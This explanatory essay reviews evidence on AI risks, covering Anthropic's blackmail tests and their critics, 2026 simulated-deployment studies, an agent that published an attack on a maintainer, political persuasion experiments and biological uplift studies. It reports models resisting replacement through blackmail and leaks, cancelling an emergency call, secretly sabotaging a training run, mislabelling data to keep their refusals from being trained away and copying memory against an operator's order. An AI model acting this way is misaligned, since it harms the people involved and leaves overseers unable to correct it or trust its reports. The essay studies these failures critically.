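A direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Some runs that did not count as blackmail were nearly as bad. In one, Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated company alert. The researchers also built a scenario they called "extremely contrived", in which Kyle was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel a call to emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled the call in more than half of their runs.

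In another variation, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, it said the situation was real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. Lynch concluded that models seem to behave worse "when they think nobody's watching".

That may be right, but the model's own verdicts determined which group each run fell into, and reasoning that is heading towards blackmail may also be more likely to describe the situation as real. Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions. Asking the question also seems to have greatly reduced the blackmail rate. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed Kyle in every run in which it gave no verdict, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or 96%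 in the table.

Anthropic stated that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments of its own or other companies' models, and that nothing in the research suggested models tended to blackmail people spontaneously. It also acknowledged that the prompts placed the important facts side by side, which may have encouraged the models to use all of them. Lynch attributed the lack of real cases to the fact that most agents in 2025 could read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval to act. If so, agents had little opportunity for blackmail, and would have more as companies gave them more freedom.

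### How the press and policy writers used the figures

Journalists covered these results better than the CAPTCHA test. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made clear that the emails were fictional. Fortune began by reporting that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", then described the fictional company. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline and warned further down that the number "requires context".

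Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted Anthropic's caveats at length but wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. Seven of the 16 models had lower rates, including one at zero. The mistake comes from the chart at the top of Anthropic's post, which shows only five models, all at 79% or above. The full results appear much later in the post. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (2026), which reran the test on smaller models, repeats the partial range, summarising the original finding as rates of 80% to 96%.

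Policy writers differed more in how they read the results. LawAI, a legal research organisation, treated them as support for long-standing warnings about rogue AI, and argued that capable AI systems will "by default" use any strategy that might succeed. The study gives little support to "by default", because Opus 4 tended to use ethical means when it had them and the control runs produced no blackmail. By contrast, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such experiments as "stress tests, not ordinary interactions" and adds that they do not show malicious objectives in deployed models.

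### Apes, actors and desserts

The best-known critique came in July 2025 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models. Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers and journalists were thrilled. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was little more than a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

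Summerfield and colleagues made four charges against scheming research, while noting that not every charge applies to every study:

1. It relies on anecdotes.
2. It often lacks hypotheses and control conditions.
3. It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
4. It describes results in exaggerated terms, especially words that imply beliefs and desires.

The first two charges fit the CAPTCHA test much better than the June blackmail study, which reported rates and had a control condition. The third is more serious. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the alarming part of such an experiment is often its cover story. If researchers instruct a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better, nobody worries when it wavers between them. When the instructions are "complete your task" and "allow yourself to be shut down", the same wavering looks like resistance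 to human control. A model that threatens Kyle to protect American competitiveness may just be giving too much weight to one of its instructions.

This argument fits some versions of the test better than others. In one version, Opus 4 had no assigned goal and its replacement shared its priorities, so the model had no second instruction of that kind to follow, yet it still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs. The comparison also leaves out that developers train models to avoid blackmail, but not to avoid a particular dessert. If a goal about industrial policy can push a model into blackmail, the people it deals with have reason to care, even if the mechanism is ordinary.

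In their fourth charge, Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a violent gangster doesn't predict how the actor will behave offstage. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail study, accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what a character wants, and that the safety of the default assistant character matters a great deal because it is the one users mostly deal with.

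### Removing one line of the prompt

The June prompts told the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Critics suspected that this line caused much of the self-preserving behaviour. Wyatt Walls, a commentator quoted by thezvi, pointed to a test suggesting that the behaviour depended on the line. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without it.

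Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had called Anthropic's research "deeply, offensively unserious work", rewrote the story used in its blackmail test to resemble ordinary business. In the rewrite, a company was moving one product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model, and the staff behaved more professionally. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in only one of 30 runs across three versions, but it accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half of them. In others it leaked the executive's affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons to stop the switch. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's results because the situation could plausibly arise.

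Nostalgebraist then deleted the line from one version and ran it ten times. Ten runs is a small sample, but the self-preserving behaviour fell from about half of runs to none, and the model tried to help with the switch. When nostalgebraist deleted the same line from Anthropic's original scenario, blackmail continued. So the original scenario put enough pressure on the model to produce blackmail without the line, while the milder version did not put enough pressure on it to produce self-preserving behaviour.

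Later work also found that small changes in wording had large effects. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* covers seven models much smaller than the ones Anthropic tested. Three never blackmailed anybody. Ministral 8B's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% after the researchers added three lines permitting it to use all available information, including personal information. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026), stating a probability that somebody would audit the model's actions reduced harmful behaviour by 18 to 49 percentage points across three leading models. An operator could change these rates by accident, and few operators would test for it.

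### What a contrived test is for

Hubinger agreed with Summerfield and colleagues that the field needed more rigour, but argued that they had misunderstood the purpose of the blackmail study. Researchers who want to know how likely a model is to misbehave need careful controls, he said, because it is easy to make a model show almost any tendency by asking for it. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, honest and harmless in every situation, and the study's red-teamers needed only one clear case in which that training failed. Hubinger also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic had "admitted" the artificial set-up in an appendix, because the main text discussed it repeatedly.

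He conceded that the models were probably continuing the prompt as if it were fiction, but did not think this excused the behavior. A model that commits blackmail whenever a prompt resembles a thriller has a fault, and developers need to know about it. He described the work as one step in a search for the most realistic setting in which models still misbehave.

The existence-proof argument is sound, because the study showed that the safety training of 2025 did not reliably prevent blackmail, however artificial the scenario was. But Anthropic went somewhat further, calling the agreement between companies' models "a sign of a more fundamental risk" and comparing the models to employees who turn on their employers. This was a prediction about models in use, and to support it, Anthropic needed to explain which real situations would put similar pressure on a model. Nostalgebraist's main complaint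 was that it had not done so.

*AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* (2026) argues that real deployments are often as strange as the tests. Programmers run coding agents unsupervised overnight, in a loop that repeats the same prompt until the task is finished. Developers write system prompts with emphatic instructions in capital letters. The essay also quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's staff were using for ordinary coding. In one case the model used an internal tool in an unsupported way by setting a variable whose name warned that anyone misusing it would be fired. In another it shut down all of a user's processes because one appeared to be broken. These were reckless shortcuts rather than schemes, and the essay presents them mainly as a risk of accidents. Still, its examples weaken the assumption that pressure and missing supervision occur only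 in laboratories.

### Anthropic's explanation and the retraining

Anthropic published its own diagnosis in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from other training, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were conversations without tool use. When placed in an agent's role, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and did what an AI in such a story might do.

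The AI character in the 2025 blackmail study was called Alex, which may have raised the blackmail rates for Claude models. The evidence comes from a different but related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

This explanation supports the critics' view of what caused the behavior and Hubinger's view that it matters. The model was in a sense playing a role, as Summerfield and colleagues had suggested. But nobody had asked it to, and an agent with a real email account could do serious damage while playing that role.

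The retraining experiments also showed that a model may learn little from examples of good behaviour alone. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

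The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test, and that Anthropic had eliminated the behaviour from its production models. It described the remedy as stories about AIs in "the same kinds of cornering scenarios", which does not distinguish models trained on scenarios resembling the test from models that were not. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can stop the test from detecting a problem without removing it, and that even Opus 4.5's zero applies only to the situations they tested.

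### Simulated deployments in 2026

In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They used one AI model to simulate the colleagues, files and tools that a second model encountered over a long working session. The second model could usually refuse or object openly. They report four kinds of failure, all in fictional settings.

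In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project that would remove some of another model's capacity for introspection. Gemini had objected to the project, and the team had overruled it. In one run it secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed while changing nothing, and then posted a routine summary. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many interfered openly.

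In the second scenario, a founder closing a start-up asked the agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers class most of this as harmful compliance because the founder asked for it. In a third scenario, managers told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop a safety problem, and the model then coached a nervous employee into raising it with outsiders.

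The fourth test best answers the demand for controlled experiments. The researchers asked models to label transcripts by whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the model about how the label would be used. When a "non-compliant" label would help to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When a "compliant" label would do so, it was wrong in 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of cases under the first condition, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

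Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these rates as a ranking. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and 20 runs are too few for a precise estimate, since a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of around 16%. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 sabotage runs, its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. Such awareness can lower or raise a model's failure rate. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its failure rate in the original blackmail scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

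### An agent that attacked a maintainer

By then, something similar had happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In his account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project had been struggling with poor AI-written contributions and required any new code to come with a human who understood it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools to act on behalf of a private user. Shambaugh closed the request, and according to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice.

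Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reported that the agent later apologised. Particle.news noted that it was unclear whether the agent or a human operator wrote the apology. A human may also have written the attack, although Willison thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded by itself.

The incident partly resembles the blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, and in both cases an agent attacked the reputation of a person who stood in its way. But MJ Rathbun held no secret and faced no shutdown. The incident is worse than the test in one respect, because nobody had closed off harmless alternatives such as finding another project. The incident also fits Lynch's explanation for the absence of cases in 2025, since OpenClaw let agents publish without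 a person's approval.

Lynch and colleagues have since run a test inspired by the incident. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of an OpenClaw agent whose operator was shutting it down and had told it to comply. The model copied its memory files to a public page, and when the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy.

One public case shows that an agent in use can retaliate against a person. The rate is unknown because nobody has published how many agents have had their work rejected. If a thousand had, the rate would be at least one in a thousand, but if ten million had, it could be as low as one in ten million. Collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can show whether a kind of event recurs, but they don't record how many times it could have happened, and they depend on somebody noticing and reporting each event. They also include tests, such as the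 TaskRabbit and blackmail experiments, alongside events in use, so a growing number of entries may partly reflect more testing. A company that runs agents could get better evidence by searching its logs for every time somebody blocked or replaced an agent and counting how often the agent retaliated.

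## Persuasion experiments and their bearing on elections

Researchers have begun to measure how often the conditions of political persuasion experiments arise in use, which they have not done for blackmail tests. The experiments show that a chatbot can shift people's political opinions in a single conversation, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* presented such results as raising urgent questions about future elections. But the participants had agreed to have the conversation. In November 2026, three political scientists reported that the effect was about a tenth as large when a chatbot argued covertly while people used it for their own purposes.

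### The standard experiment and its results

Researchers usually recruit paid participants through an online panel. Each participant rates a political statement, often on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Researchers then randomly assign the participant either to a chatbot instructed to persuade or to a control condition, such as a chat about something non-political. Afterwards, the participant rates the statement again. The design ensures that a conversation on the chosen subject takes place, which might not happen in ordinary life.

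*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest set of persuasion experiments at the time, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

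Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, although they made the most persuasive models less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

These points measure average movement along a scale. Someone who goes from 30 to 39 has moved by about the average amount but still disagrees.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinion on British policy questions by about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary panel members by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

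The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the human debaters mainly because it wrote more. In conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The full advantage therefore depends on people being willing to read long messages.

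The last experiment in the series measured behaviour. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Real donations are better evidence than answers on a rating scale, but the participants were giving away a small sum they had only just received, and the canvassers had to type their appeals to strangers.

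### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and a phone app and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever it could do so naturally. Two other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The researchers paid everybody to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the subjects.

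Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the survey had been a referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Lack of exposure to the argument explains only part of the gap. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did receive the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

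The covert chatbot's passing mentions of basic income were also weak arguments. In conversations where the subject came up, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect at the end of eight weeks. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15, about four times the covert effect rather than ten.

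The open conversation treatment resembles a campaign's chatbot texting a voter who is willing to reply, which happened in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, some of them intended to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, was one candidate using them. The covert treatment resembles a company secretly telling its chatbot to promote a policy. Velez and colleagues mention a crude precedent from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

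Neither treatment is much like a voter asking for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in a mayoral primary and was told to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass. The closest evidence is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant seems to work much better when the user is already discussing the subject.

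### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Participants in the basic-income experiment knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content. Researchers at the University of Zurich had earlier avoided that problem by not telling participants about their experiment. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they used dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The researchers checked each comment before posting it. BGR reported that the AI posed as trauma counsellors and political activists, among others, and tailored its arguments to users' posting histories. iAfrica reported that the AI's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

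Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their mind. The draft paper claimed that, by this measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reported this result and the researchers' failure to disclose the experiment. The draft also claimed that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

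The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, they made it public in April 2025, complained to the university and called it psychological manipulation. The researchers replied that "the benefits outweigh the risks". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands.

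The university at first stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The researchers then decided not to publish.

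The claimed result is weaker evidence than its real-world setting suggests. People post on r/changemyview because they want somebody to argue with them, so the audience was unusually willing. A delta is a public acknowledgement and does not measure how far an opinion moved or whether the change lasted. If human comments rarely earn deltas, a rate three to six times higher could still be a small absolute difference. When a comment came from a supposed trauma counsellor, the invented life story may have persuaded people as much as the argument did. Without a published paper, outsiders cannot easily separate these explanations.

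The experiment achieved this realism by including users without giving them a chance to refuse. Some may have revealed personal things to a fictitious counsellor. The moderators also doubted that the study had been necessary. They pointed out, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* but, as the title suggests, did not want such research to stop. The basic-income experiment later achieved much of the same realism with participants who had agreed to take part.

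### From a changed opinion to a changed election

None of these experiments measured votes. A shift in opinion is an early step between a test result and a public effect, and researchers have published estimates for several of the later steps.

A chatbot can persuade people only if they talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a political conversation with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

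Voters also seldom bring up elections with the chatbots they already use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Campaigns make political conversations more common, and Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that their share rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May.

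To affect an election, persuasion has to last until people vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 study again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect when participants made a new decision about donating, roughly four and a half months after the first. A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before the vote or contact them repeatedly.

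Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost reported that in experiments during the 2024 US presidential campaign, a conversation of about six minutes shifted support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is more than campaign videos usually produce, but less than half the average effect in the 2025 policy experiments. It doesn't mean that 4% of participants would have voted differently.

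In an election, the opposing campaign will respond, which most persuasion experiments don't allow. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, and later corrections reversed the increases. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out.

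People who have changed their minds must also turn out to vote, and opinion data are a poor guide to whether they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition right after a conversation, and it usually happens on a later day. In the United States, public records show who voted, so a campaign could randomly choose which supporters its chatbot contacts and measure the effect on turnout directly.

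Chen and colleagues combined several of these steps to estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, repeats the comparison as a sign that persuasion is now, at least in theory, very cheap. But Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements have only 1% of their survey effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, their cost would rise to between $340 and $530.

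The 14% may understate the effect of chatbots, since people who choose to have a conversation probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start. Chatbots have also improved. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. But the ranking of the two methods still depends on the discount for chatbots, which nobody has measured.

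By the same figures, showing the $1 offer to a million voters would cost a campaign about $32,000 and lead to about 8,800 conversations. Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of five percentage points, which would mean roughly 440 new supporters. If two-thirds of those vote (an invented figure), the campaign gains about 300 votes, or about 40 if the 14% discount factor applies. This rough estimate ignores any response from the opponent and counts agreement with a policy as a vote for the candidate who proposes it. A few hundred votes occasionally decide an election. The campaign could also repeat the offer, though the people most willing to talk would probably have done so the first time.

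### Whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low

Those who think the experiments exaggerate the danger mostly argue that people's attention is hard to get outside the laboratory. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting attention is the real difficulty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies impose the conversation on participants and ignore whether people consider such outreach legitimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them.

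Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They wrote in 2025 that perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion is how willing people are to sustain long political discussions outside a survey.

The opposing argument is that no survey experiment reproduces a chatbot that someone has used daily for a year. Such a chatbot may remember the user's worries and have earned their trust, and it can return to a subject many times. In 2025, Chen and colleagues expected that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them. The company that runs a chatbot could also train it to persuade. Such training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% in the 2025 experiments, whereas Velez and colleagues only changed their chatbot's instructions.

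The basic-income experiment found little support for part of this argument. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, although they received more than twice as many persuasive messages. But the experiment was a mild test of repetition, because basic income came up in only two or three conversations per person, on average, during the covert group's eight weeks, and participants had used the chatbot for a month beforehand. A company willing to slant every answer about taxes, jobs and welfare would deliver far more persuasive messages, though outside auditors would also have more chances to notice the slant.

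Velez and colleagues think that users would punish such a company. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it, so their usage is weak evidence of how many customers a real company would lose.

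The experiment is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in ordinary use, and it makes a large, unnoticed shift in public opinion look unlikely. The estimated shift was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. The researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income, which they chose because few Americans hold firm views about it. But a one-point shift among the users of a popular chatbot could still decide a close election, and Tadepalli's search for visible effects would probably miss it, because election results move by more than that for many other reasons.

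## Biological risk: from answers on a screen to work in a laboratory

A chatbot can change someone's political opinion with text alone, but anyone who wants its help with dangerous biology has to turn its answers into work with cells, chemicals and equipment, and can fail at any step. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, usually the internet.

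The measured uplift depends heavily on the task. Two studies from February 2026 gave biology novices models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI roughly quadrupled the odds of success on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many people completed a sequence of tasks in a working laboratory.

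### Forty thousand molecules that nobody made

One of the best-known results in this area came from specialists and concerned toxic chemicals rather than biological agents. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, has software that proposes new molecules and predicts how they would act in the body. The software normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic, but for a talk at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company made it reward toxicity instead.

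*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces the 2022 paper that Fabio Urbina and colleagues wrote about the exercise. In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that "scored within our desired threshold". They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX.

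The team did not make or test any of the 40,000 molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they also chose not to narrow the list by computer. The 40,000 are therefore predictions that passed a cut-off the researchers had chosen, and a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the scoring worked, but little evidence of its accuracy for unfamiliar structures. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, explains that the exercise showed how easily somebody could redirect drug-design software, not that the new molecules were toxic.

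It also did not measure uplift. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal points out that even known chemical weapons are difficult to make and handle safely, and that new ones with unknown properties would be harder. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the worry unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. An attacker doesn't need a new molecule, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo showed in 1995 when it killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent that chemists already knew.

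As with the MIT essay study, the overstatement began in the paper itself. It called the exercise a "computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons", although the company had made nothing. A press release from a co-author's university, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), presented predictions as fact when it described 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", though it added that nobody had produced them. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) referred to chemical weapons in its headline but "bioweapons" in its text.

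The Verge's report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Suggests 40,000 New Possible Chemical Weapons In Just Six Hours*, kept some of the uncertainty by calling the molecules "potentially lethal". But *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a podcast by stating that the model could design thousands of weapons at least as toxic as VX. The title of Nasser's (2022) radio documentary, *40,000 Recipes for Murder*, overstated what the software had produced, because a molecule's structure does not include instructions for making it. The Japanese headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still referred to 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

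### Examinations for models

The cheapest way for developers to test a model's biological capability is to give it a set of questions. The pandemic-preparedness group SecureBio introduced one such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. Its questions cover problems that come up in laboratory work. For each question, the model must select every correct statement from a list, and it gets no credit for a partly correct answer. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

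The result surprised SecureBio because the questions were meant to require tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire through practice. Jasper Götting, a researcher there, offered an explanation in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* People may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold all its scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience. A model that has read most of what virologists have written may not have that difficulty.

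Still, a high score measures what the model can do when an expert has phrased the question. Hong and colleagues note that novices may not know what to ask next or may not recognise a wrong answer. Such a benchmark has no human user, so it can only suggest how much uplift is possible.

### Written plans and developers' trials

Earlier studies included human participants but no laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked teams to act as attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were.

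OpenAI's 2024 study, by Patwardhan and colleagues, had 50 biology experts and 50 students answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

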